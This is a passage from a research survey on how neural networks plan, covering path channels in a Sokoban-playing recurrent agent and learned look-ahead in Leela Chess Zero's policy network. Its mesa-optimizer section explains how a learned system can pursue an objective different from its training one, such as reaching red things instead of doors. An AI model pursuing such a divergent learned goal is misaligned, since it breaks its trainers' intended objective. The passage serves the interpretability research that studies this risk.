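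These results strongly support the claim that most of the plan is in the path channels, and direct edits to those channels also support it. Editing the box-movement channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for the earlier probe. Editing the agent-movement channels redirected it in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The agent-movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the researchers didn't limit the test to those moments.

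The explanation of the algorithm is less complete. It relies on kernels averaged over many channels, and most of the individual kernels for extending a downward push don't show the ideal pattern. It also mostly ignores the cell state, a second set of stored values in each layer, even though replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step reduced performance by 21.3%.

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which can save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change the chosen route for no apparent reason. In one level from the 2024 study, the agent repeatedly pushed one box onto a target, removed it, and put another there. Researchers therefore understand how the network finds a route for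 one box much better than how it coordinates four.

Taufeeque and colleagues did find the same main structures in four networks trained with other seeds.

### Search, and the claim of a mesa-optimizer

The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. Researchers could use a probe to read the expected reward for the whole position very accurately, but they found no separate values for competing plans. They suspected that the probe's output mostly reflected the number of squares on the agent's planned path, since each step reduces the reward. The thinking time a level needed also correlated only weakly with the amount of work A*, a standard search algorithm, did to solve it. This is weak evidence against search, because the network could be using a different search method.

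The later analysis of the weights gives better evidence for search. The network represents competing routes at the same time, and their activation values determine which one it keeps. But the alternatives are often only parts of a route for one box, and a higher value doesn't necessarily mean a better result. This fits a loose definition of search that includes partial plans, but the network doesn't appear to work out several complete solutions and compare their rewards.

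In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is a learned system, such as a neural network, that fits this definition. Its objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to reach red things instead, which would only become clear in a maze with blue doors.

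Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally, however good its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. The agent's benefit from thinking time was therefore not enough to show that it was an optimizer, although *Pacing outside the box*, a post about the 2024 study, already described it as a mesa-optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues now have evidence from inside the network. They identify the process that extends, prunes and selects routes as the search, and argue that the path-channel values act as a learned value function. Targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones, and the network selects the stronger route.

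They also argue that this learned objective differs from the training reward, because the reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, while the path channels don't record a route's length. They tested this with a box that had two routes to its target, one of 13 squares and one of seven. They wrote both routes, except for the last two squares of each, into the network's starting activations, and the network chose the longer route. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network seems to favour routes that connect quickly, which in normal play are usually the short ones.

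A critic could use the same experiment against them, because nothing in the network appears to represent "connect as quickly as possible" as a goal. The preference for connecting quickly follows from how fast activation spreads through the kernels. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective a system uses in its search from one that merely describes its behaviour, and this preference looks more like the second kind. The path values are also both the plan and its score, so it is hard to identify a separate objective that the plan is meant to satisfy.

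Another objection is that the definition may include systems too simple to be interesting. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from an earlier project in the same line of research, describes a network that can connect any two points in a maze by eliminating dead ends. It calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", but notes that the network's range of possible goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable optimizers. DRC(3,3) has to handle several boxes and irreversible moves, but its goals are also narrow. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

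The network does much more than a bottle cap, since it represents alternative routes and discards those that fail. We can reasonably call it a mesa-optimizer if "connect each box to a target" counts as an explicitly represented objective. The evidence for such an objective is weaker than the evidence for planning, because the main experiments changed the network's routes and not its goal. A more direct test would be to change a target's location in the network's internal representation while leaving the board and the path channels alone. If the same kernels then built a route to the new location, that would be better evidence that the network has a goal separate from its plan.

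## Sokoban planning across seeds, architectures, board sizes and another game

The path channels and extension kernels described so far come from a single trained network. Researchers have looked for the same mechanism in networks with other seeds, depths and architectures, and in one other game. They studied the networks most similar to the original in the most detail, and there is less evidence about those that differ more.

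### Four more seeds

Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks that differ from the original in their random seed. They had labelled the original's 96 channels by hand, but they labelled the new networks' channels automatically. Their method measures how well each channel's activation at a square predicts that a box or the agent will later move in a given direction from there. This measure, AUC, is the chance that a random square where the move happens has a higher activation than a random square where it doesn't. A channel gets a label if its AUC is above 0.95. It counts as long-term if it predicts moves 50 steps ahead better than the next move, and short-term if it predicts the next move better.

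The researchers checked the method against their hand labels for the original network. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of labels that are correct with the share of channels found, was 73.7%. If those two shares are equal, about a quarter of its labels are wrong and it misses about a quarter of the channels. It found 31 box-movement channels, while the researchers had counted 20, so its counts are more useful for comparing the networks than as exact totals.

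| Network | Box channels | Agent channels | Long-term | Short-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 5 | 33 |
| Seed 2 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 26 |
| Seed 3 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Seed 4 | 27 | 8 | 5 | 30 |
| Seed 5 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 28 |

All five networks have short-term and long-term path channels, as well as kernels that extend routes forward and backward. In most of them, short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, as the winner-takes-all process requires.

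The kernel comparison is better evidence of recurrence than matching probes would be, because kernels are the weights that perform the computation. It suggests that the algorithm recurs and that each network builds it from similar parts, though in varying numbers. Networks trained on group operations varied more, since the seed changed which encodings they used. But the kernels are averages over many channels, and Taufeeque and colleagues report no ablations or edits for the new seeds, so the other networks might depend less on their path channels than the original does.

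The architecture may account for much of the agreement. A 3×3 kernel passes information only to neighbouring squares, so extending a route one square at a time is an obvious solution for any network built this way.

Bush and colleagues' DRC(3,3) agent is another partial replication. It received a symbolic description of the board instead of an image and trained for 250 million steps instead of 2 billion. Its decoded routes also grew from both ends, although Bush and colleagues didn't examine its kernels.

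### When the structure forms

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked at saved copies of the original network from different points in training. They measured the average weight $s$ that connects each short-term box channel to itself and the average weight $c$ that connects channels for different directions. They combined the two as

$$\frac{s - c}{|s| + |c|}$$

A winner-takes-all process needs a positive $s$ and a negative $c$, which gives a value of +1. The value was about −1 for the first 10 million steps and reached +1 at about 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training.

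The change looks more sudden than it was because the formula depends mainly on the signs of the weights. It gives +1 for $s = 0.01$ and $c = -0.01$, and also for $s = 0.5$ and $c = -0.2$, which are roughly the values at the end of training. The connections had the right signs by 19 million steps, but they kept growing long afterwards. The researchers tracked only these selection weights, so it is less clear when the extension kernels form.

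Bush and colleagues found that planning also appears early in their agent. They saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training and gave each copy five extra thinking steps on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels. The copies whose plans were easier to decode gained more from the extra thinking steps. This correlation alone doesn't show that one causes the other, since both could improve with training, but it fits the evidence from edits that the agent acts on its plan.

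### Larger boards

DRC(3,3) applies the same kernels to every square, so all of it except the final MLP can run on a board of any size. The MLP accepts only the 10×10 boards used in training. On larger boards, researchers replace it with a small probe that predicts the next move from the last layer and matches the MLP's choice 77.9% of the time.

With this change, the network solves some levels much larger than any it trained on, but it fails if the routes are too long. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a zig-zag level that they could enlarge by lengthening its alleys. The network solved it up to 15×15 but no larger. It also solved the 20×20 level with the dead end described earlier, but not the 30×30 or 40×40 versions.

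The plan fades as it spreads, so on the 40×40 board the network couldn't extend a route beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training had made the kernels strong enough only for small boards, where boxes and targets are never far apart.

Suppose each extension of a route passes on 80% of a square's activation (an invented figure). An activation that starts at 1 falls to 0.11 after 10 squares and 0.001 after 30. If we multiply the weights by 1.2, each extension passes on 96%, and 0.29 remains after 30 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent weights that update the network's stored activations by 1.2. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the dead-end level up to 40×40. On much larger boards the plan faded again, as it would in the example, where 0.02 remains after 100 squares.

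A larger factor causes a different problem. Multiplying by 1.4 raises the invented figure to 112%, so activation grows with every square until the network's squashing functions limit it. Stray activations grow too, and a wrong route can probably sustain itself even after it reaches a wall. This is consistent with the result on the 40×40 board at a factor of 1.4, where the plan got stuck in a loop, the network could no longer erase it, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically at each step. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that helps, but the results in its appendix show 1.2 working and 1.4 failing.

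The experiment supports the explanation of how routes grow, since the researchers used that explanation to find a repair without retraining the network. But they describe only two level designs. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well than strengthening all the recurrent weights that update the stored activations, so long routes seem to depend on more than the path channels.

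### Other depths and architectures

Bush and colleagues tested four other agents the same way they tested DRC(3,3), with probes, extra computation and edits. Two were DRC networks with different numbers of layers and ticks. The third was a ResNet, a single-pass convolutional network that keeps no memory between moves, and the fourth was a DRC(3,3) agent that played Mini PacMan.

| Agent | Probes find planned moves | Plan improves with computation | Edits redirect the agent |
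|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | Yes | Yes, over 45 extra ticks | Yes, less reliably for boxes |
| DRC(9,1) | Yes, but only in layers 6 to 9 | Yes, over 5 extra ticks | Yes, with vectors four times as strong |
| ResNet | Yes | Yes, from layer to layer | Yes, with vectors four times as strong |
| DRC(3,3), Mini PacMan | Yes, up to 16 steps ahead | In a few examples | No test reported |

DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times per move, and DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once. Both perform nine layer computations per move, as DRC(3,3) does, but the three networks have different numbers of weights. After 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. With five thinking steps, DRC(1,9) solved 0.8% more of the medium-difficulty levels and DRC(9,1) solved 5.3% more.

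In DRC(9,1), only part of the network represents the plan. Probes decoded planned box moves most accurately in layers 6 to 8 and planned agent moves in layers 8 and 9. Edits to box routes worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network can change its box plan only in layer 6 and uses later layers to work out the agent's steps. DRC(9,1) also needed more moves to settle on a plan than the agents with several ticks per move did.

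How much a network gains from thinking time is a poor guide to how well it plans. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, a DRC(1,1) agent, which has one layer and one tick, solved only 28.1% of medium levels. Six thinking steps raised this to 33.9%, a larger gain than DRC(3,3) made with the same extra time. Neither group reports looking for a plan inside DRC(1,1).

The ResNet has 24 blocks, each with its own weights, and has to build its plan from scratch at every move. Probes for box moves became more accurate until about layer 10, and probes for agent moves until about layer 16. This matches DRC(3,3), where the box routes also seem to come first. For four levels, Bush and colleagues drew the plan decoded at each of the first ten layers. The plan grew from both boxes and targets, and in two of the levels it was a complete solution by layer 10.

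Edits to the ResNet worked very well in the first layer, where the probes were less accurate than in later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a first plan there and later refines it. A strong edit this early might instead change how the network represents the board, for example by making the short route look blocked. The agent would then take the long route even if the edited activations weren't part of a plan. The edits show that these activations affect the agent's behavior, but they are weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than the kernels in the five DRC(3,3) networks.

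### Sixty times as many weights

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained much larger Sokoban agents. These also use recurrent convolutional layers, but each layer contains several blocks that work in parallel, and the network runs only once per move. They probed four agents, with one, two, four and eight layers. The published layer sizes imply that each agent has 15 or 16 blocks of about 5 million weights. That is roughly 80 million weights in total, about 60 times as many as in DRC(3,3). Because this total is nearly the same for all four agents, the comparison varies depth while holding size almost constant.

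They trained probes to predict the direction of the agent's moves at each square. They set a threshold for each agent so that about 93% of the predicted directions were correct, and compared how much of the agent's later path the probes recovered. The four-layer agent had a more complete plan at first, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves. The one-layer agent narrowed the gap with the eight-layer agent but didn't quite close it. A shallow network can apparently spread its planning over several moves, much as the original does when it walks in circles.

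Among the largest agents in the same study, the best two-layer network solved 98.5% of test levels with memory between moves, but only 52.9% without it. Networks without memory did better with more layers, and the best 16-layer one solved 93.0%. This suggests that planning in Sokoban needs many sequential steps, which a network can get from either more layers or more time.

These results extend the first claim about recurrence, that another network stores the same information, to a much larger size. They don't establish that the algorithm is the same, because Anokhin and colleagues made no edits and didn't analyse the kernels. They also probed only for the agent's moves, not the box routes.

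### Mini PacMan

In Mini PacMan, the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. If it eats a power pill, it can eat the ghosts for the next 20 turns. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on 13×13 mazes for 250 million steps, the same number as their Sokoban agent.

They first looked for the representation they had found in Sokoban, the direction from which the agent will next enter each square at any later point in the episode. They found little evidence of it. This isn't surprising, because a Mini PacMan agent has to cross most of the maze to eat all the food, and its route depends on where the ghosts go.

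After some experimentation, they found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. Probes predicted the direction of each visit much better when they were also given the activations at neighbouring squares. The agent may therefore store only which squares it will visit, or it may spread the information about direction over several squares. In Sokoban, by contrast, the activations at a single square were enough to predict direction.

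The decoded paths were connected and often led to a power pill or an edible ghost. They seemed to end at these goals instead of covering a fixed number of steps, and the agent changed large parts of them more often than in Sokoban. So the same architecture may use a different form of plan when the game changes. The evidence is preliminary, since the researchers chose the 16-step version after their first choice failed. They also report no edits to test whether the agent follows the decoded path.

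### Larger models without a weight-level account

Nobody has yet explained planning at the level of weights in a much larger Sokoban network or in a transformer that plays Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that they reverse-engineered only DRC networks and that a ResNet or transformer might learn a different algorithm.

Recent work on larger models and Sokoban mostly concerns their outputs. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) tests whether multimodal language models can recognise objects on the board, predict the result of a move, keep track of the position and solve the level. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a model that explicitly generates imagined plans, rejects those that fail and tries others. This is search, but it happens in the model's output, so it doesn't show whether the activations contain anything like path channels.

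AI agents may make it easier to analyse such models. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them to determine whether it plans, without showing them Bush and colleagues' results. The team recovered 75.8% of the main findings on average, but did not discover that the network plans from both ends. It was better at finding representations than at explaining how the network builds a plan or changing that plan. Bush and colleagues' paper may have been in the training data of the agents' language models, so the score could overstate how much the agents would find in an unfamiliar network.

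A transformer would be an especially useful case because it doesn't have to pass information from square to square. An attention head can connect a box directly to a target on the other side of the board, so a Sokoban transformer could represent the same routes as DRC(3,3) without extension kernels.

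## How Leela Chess Zero's policy network looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program. The search program plays out possible continuations, while the network suggests moves and evaluates the resulting positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies how the network chooses a move without the search program. This policy network has about 80 times as many parameters as the Sokoban agent DRC(3,3). It is also a transformer, so it has none of the 3×3 kernels that extend routes in Sokoban.

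### One token per square

The network has a residual stream of width 768 and 15 layers, each with 24 attention heads, for 360 heads in total. Jenner and colleagues give its size as 109 million parameters, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives about 95 million for the same network.

Each of the 64 squares is a token, and any square can attend to any other. Monroe and Chalmers, who trained several of Leela's transformers, explain in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) that this suits chess better than convolution does, because pieces such as bishops can act across the whole board. For each square, the input also lists the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move.

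To score a move, the network uses the final activations at only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands:

$$\text{score}(i \to j) = u_i \cdot v_j$$

The network computes the vector $u_i$ from the activations at the starting square and $v_j$ from those at the landing square, so any information it uses to rate a move must have reached one of those two squares by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve, so they looked for it there.

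The network makes a single pass for each position. A bot running a slightly smaller Leela network without search has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

### Training on the results of searches

Although the network doesn't search when it plays alone, it learned from searches. Leela's search program builds a tree of possible continuations. For each move $a$ in a position, it stores the number of visits $n_a$, the average value $Q_a$ of the positions reached through that move (from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win), and the probability $P_a$ that the policy network gave the move. At each step down the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

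$$Q_a + \frac{c\,P_a\,\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

where $n$ is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position, and $c$ sets how much the network's first impression counts. When the program reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.

Suppose that after 100 visits, an ordinary rook move has $P = 0.7$, $Q = 0.1$ and 80 visits, while a sacrifice has $P = 0.1$, $Q = 0.9$ and 5 visits. With $c = 1.5$, the rook move scores 0.23 and the sacrifice 1.15, so the program explores the sacrifice next. If the sacrifice keeps its high value, it will get most of the later visits, even though the network first gave it a probability of only 10%.

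Each move's share of visits then becomes the training target. If 450 of 600 visits go to the sacrifice, training pushes the network to assign it a probability of 75%. The network sees only the position, so in effect it learns to predict the result of a search. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from stored searches by an earlier network.

Training the network to predict the search's visits to each move rewards foresight more directly than training it to imitate human games, as Karvonen did with his chess networks. But this target doesn't determine how the network makes its predictions, because a good enough set of heuristics could also predict the visits.

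### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to judge without looking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded line of best play for both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move in a line is the first player's second.

They then filtered the puzzles using a much weaker convolutional network, with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if the weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was nearly forced. (Sandmann and colleagues, who repeated the procedure, give the thresholds as 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply.) About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

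In one of the positions, White has a knight on f4, a rook on d4 and a queen on b3, and Black's king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7. White moves the knight to g6 with check, which also clears the rook's path to h4. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn, which opens the h-file, and the rook then mates on h4.

For activation patching, each puzzle needs a second board on which the winning move no longer works. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but hardly changed the weak network's probability for it, then chose the one that changed the weak network's predictions least. In the example, the altered board differs at h6, between the rook on h4 and the king, so a piece there blocks the mate. A heuristic based only on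 the knight's move would probably miss the difference.

Leela normally receives the seven previous positions as well as the current one. The previous positions would have been hard to alter consistently, so Jenner and colleagues trained the network a little further to ignore them, and it played just as well afterwards.

These choices make look-ahead easier to detect, but they mean the experiments don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it always does. The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47% in the original set.

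### The square where the third move lands

The researchers patched in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured how much each patch lowered the log odds of the winning move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability.

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average. A reduction of that size divides the odds by $e^{1.88}$, or about 6.6, so a move with a probability of 50% would fall to 13%, and a move at 90% would fall to 58%.

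For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% only to 37%. This baseline is demanding because it uses the strongest of about 61 squares in each puzzle.

The important square changes with depth. In early layers it is the altered square (h6 in the example), because the two boards differ nowhere else. In the middle layers it is the third move's landing square (h4), and in late layers it is the first move's landing square (g6), where the network computes the score. Information about the rook's later move therefore seems to reach the knight's landing square before the network selects a move.

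### Heads that carry the information

To find out how the information moves, Jenner and colleagues patched each attention head separately. One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), stood out. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest attention weight ran from the first move's landing square to the third's. In those puzzles, the head copies information from the third move's landing square to the first's (from h4 to g6 in the example).

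They tested this by setting that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The first result is striking for a change to one of about 1.5 million attention weights, but in most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5. L12H12 can't be the only route, and Sandmann and colleagues found that another head, L13H3, partly backs it up.

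L12H12 also seems to specialize in sacrifices. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, removing the other 4,095 weights hurt the network's performance more than removing the one between the first and third moves.

Other heads attend to squares that are one knight, bishop or rook move away. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread across all the layers. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece will do after its next move. If a rook is going to h4, for example, the rook heads could convey that it would then attack h8.

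To test this, they blocked information leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for that type of piece. They left the connection to the piece's starting square open so that the network could still represent the move itself. In 60% of puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or doing the same at a random square, had little effect. This test included only lines longer than three moves, so that the third move had consequences to analyse.

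The controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. It is less certain that the heads work out consequences, because blocking them may also cut a route by which information about the third move reaches the first. The heads probably have simpler functions too. Monroe and Chalmers found that most heads in a later network with 243 million parameters follow the way some piece moves, even when no such piece is left on the board.

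### Reading the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe with the same form as L12H12's attention calculation. Given the first move's landing square $t_1$, it scores every square $y$ as the landing square of the third move:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c\big)$$

Here $h_y$ and $h_{t_1}$ are the activations at the two squares, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned during training. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same kind then finds the square the piece comes from.

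The first probe was most accurate after layer 12, where it identified the correct landing square 92% of the time. Sandmann and colleagues reached 90% accuracy with the original network, which receives the earlier positions.

The same kind of probe reached 15% on a network with random weights. A random guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so the probe can learn something from the board alone, such as which squares often matter after a given first move. The gap between 15% and 92% must come from what the network learned. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the probe combines tactical features, such as "a rook could give check here", into a prediction that the network never makes, because a random network hasn't learned those features. The patching results are better evidence that the network uses the third move. The probe results also show that the network's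 activations identify that move quite precisely.

### One puzzle from layer to layer

Sandmann and colleagues later applied a version of the logit lens to the knight sacrifice to get the move probabilities after each layer. They number the layers from 0, so the final output comes after layer 14.

| After layer | Knight to g6 | Rook to c4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 5.1% |
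| 11 | 35.3% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 13 | 33.2% | 0.3% |
| Final | 70.7% | 0.2% |

The rook move attacks Black's queen, so a simple heuristic would favour it. It leads from layer 4 to layer 8, and the knight sacrifice leads from layer 9. The sacrifice's probability rises steeply between layers 10 and 12, about where patching shows information moving from the third move's square to the first's. Part of that rise happens at layer 11, before L12H12 has acted, so other components must contribute. The sacrifice's probability dips at layer 13, as the probability of a quiet pawn move to h4 rises to 17.7%.

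In this puzzle the sacrifice recovers, but Sandmann and colleagues also found many in which the last layers override a correct solution.

### The fifth and seventh moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer sequences of moves and sorted the puzzles by where the moves land. Each move gets a digit for its landing square, and the squares are numbered in the order they first appear. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on h4.

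| Pattern | What happens | Heads with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece, and the player moves elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | Both sides capture on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that has just replied | None stands out |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None stands out |

The effect of patching the third move's square also varied by puzzle type. It was largest in type 112, smaller in type 123 and smallest in type 122. A single average over all the puzzles, such as 1.88, therefore hides large differences between types.

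Cruz found similar differences for the fifth move, depending on the pattern of the last three moves. In 11223 puzzles, the player sacrifices two pieces on different squares and then moves to a third square. The last three moves follow the 112 pattern, and patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect. In 11233 puzzles, where the last three moves follow the 122 pattern, the effect was barely visible.

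The attention head L12H12 seems to work at both distances. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the fifth move's square to the third move's square and directly to the first's. Cruz concludes that the head responds to a pattern of moves, whether the pattern comes at the start of a line or later. Some puzzle types don't fit this account. In 12334 puzzles, for example, the head mainly carries information from the third move, but the account predicts the fifth.

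The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Cruz collected 2,200 seven-move puzzles with a less strict filter, and patching the last landing square had a small effect in most types of puzzle. Probes for that square did only slightly better than probes on a random network. Cruz suggests that the network can look ahead only about this far.

The network may also treat checkmates separately. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in mate, and another head, L12H17, matters more in lines that don't.

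Cruz acknowledges that these results can't show whether the network plans or has learned sophisticated pattern matching. The strong dependence on puzzle type is consistent with a collection of learned tactical patterns, such as a sacrifice followed by a check. But if the head recognizes the same pattern two moves later, the network must already represent something about the position after those two moves. It would then be applying a learned pattern to a future position, which is both pattern matching and look-ahead.

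### The opponent's moves

Patching gives little evidence that the network considers the opponent's replies, as a chess player must when looking ahead. When the second move, the opponent's first reply, lands on its own square, patching that square has little effect. Cruz found the same for the fourth move. In most of the puzzles, the first two moves share a square, so patching can't separate their effects. In the example, replacing the activations at g6 disrupts both the knight's move to that square and the pawn's capture there.

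Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why the replies seem unimportant, but they suggest two possible reasons. They chose puzzles with obvious replies, which the network may need little computation to find. The measure may also be unsuited to the question. If the network no longer accounts for the opponent's best defence, it may rate the first move just as highly or even higher, so the move's log odds won't fall.

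Cruz's probes identified the opponent's moves with high accuracy in puzzles where all five moves land on different squares. They were less accurate on the fourth move than on the fifth. The baseline from a random network was notably higher for the second move than for later moves, so high accuracy on the second move is weaker evidence that the network represents that move. The network probably represents the opponent's replies, but nobody has shown that its choice of move depends on them.

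### Two lines at once

Search requires comparing alternatives, but Jenner and colleagues tested only one line per puzzle. Cruz looked for positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and both moves had a clear continuation. The two first moves and the two third moves all had to land on different squares, and the recorded best line couldn't end in checkmate. Of about four million puzzles, 609 qualified.

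Patching the landing square of either line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. The network therefore represents continuations of both lines, and each continuation supports its own line's first move. L12H12 also carried information within each line, with little sign of a connection between the two lines. However, the effects were small, and each type of puzzle that Cruz reports in detail has only 36 to 111 examples.

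This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along more than one line, but it may compare the lines only in the final step. Suppose first moves A and B have equal scores, so each gets a probability of 50%. If patching the third move in B's line lowers B's score by 0.5, A's probability rises to 62% because probabilities must add up to 1, even though A's score hasn't changed. The network could score each first move separately, using that move's continuation, and never compare the lines before its output.

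The network meets a loose definition of search, because it represents alternative lines and its choice depends on them. A stricter one might require more comparison between lines, and neither study found a separate value for each line or a step in which the network drops the worse one, as the Sokoban agent does with competing routes. Jenner and colleagues also say they can't yet describe the look-ahead algorithm precisely. One obstacle is an extra MLP that adjusts every head's attention using the whole board, which makes it hard to trace why L12H12 attends to a particular square.

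The two lines may not always stay separate. Cruz found no Lichess puzzle with two different first moves that each force mate in two, so he built some by hand. In one, the network chose neither mate, although L12H12 still attended weakly to the right squares. The head also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other.

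## Chess and Go networks of other sizes, and look-ahead that is overridden

Nearly all the detailed evidence of look-ahead in chess comes from one Leela network. Jenner and colleagues used their much smaller network only to select puzzles and altered boards, and didn't search it for look-ahead.

The puzzles couldn't have revealed look-ahead in the smaller network, even if it looks ahead in easier positions. It gives almost the same output for the original and altered boards, so activation patching has little to trace. A fair test would need puzzles that the smaller network solves, each paired with an altered board that an even weaker network treats much like the original.

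### Stronger play in larger chess transformers

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained chess transformers of three sizes (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They took positions from 10 million human games and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Each transformer learned to predict these estimates from a position and a proposed move. To choose a move, a program runs the transformer once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

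| Network, without search | Elo in a shared tournament | Elo against Lichess bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| 136 million parameters | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| 270 million parameters | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| A Leela policy network | 2292 | 2224 | 88.6% |

The largest transformer also reached 2895 against human players on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

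Larger networks may play better because they look further ahead, but they can also store more tactical patterns and judge positions more accurately. The measures of strength in the table are only loosely related. The 270-million-parameter transformer and the Leela network are about equally strong in the tournament, yet the transformer fails fewer than half as many puzzles. The smallest transformer solves about as many puzzles as Leela but is 267 Elo points weaker, which corresponds to an expected score of only about 18% in a match between them. Even solving a whole puzzle doesn't require look-ahead, because the network receives the new position before each of its moves and only has to find the next move.

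Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles, so more layers didn't always help. They suggest that a transformer could spread the steps of a search over its layers, which would explain why depth helps. But later layers could also combine simple heuristics into better ones.

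Poor play can be just as ambiguous, because it may have causes other than a lack of foresight. The training data gives every forced mate the same value, a 100% chance of winning, so the networks aren't trained to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. This alone could explain why they sometimes switch between winning plans until the game ends in a draw.

A network's strength can even change while its size and weights stay the same. Maia-3, a chess transformer with eight layers, imitates human players and takes their Elo rating as an input. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised this input from 700 to 2500. At each level, Litman removed every attention head in turn and measured the change in a move's score. The average depth of the heads that matter is

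$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total effect of removing the heads in layer $\ell$, one at a time. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rose. It also moved deeper for quiet moves and blunders, though by less.

The first moves of long combinations didn't shift the most, though they should have if a higher rating made the network look further ahead. Compared with the network's best alternative move, mates in one shifted by an extra 0.15 layers and mates in three by an extra 0.12, a difference within the margin of error. Litman didn't test for look-ahead directly. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features in Maia-3 that respond to forks and pins, but both heuristics and look-ahead could use those features.

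### Ladders in Go

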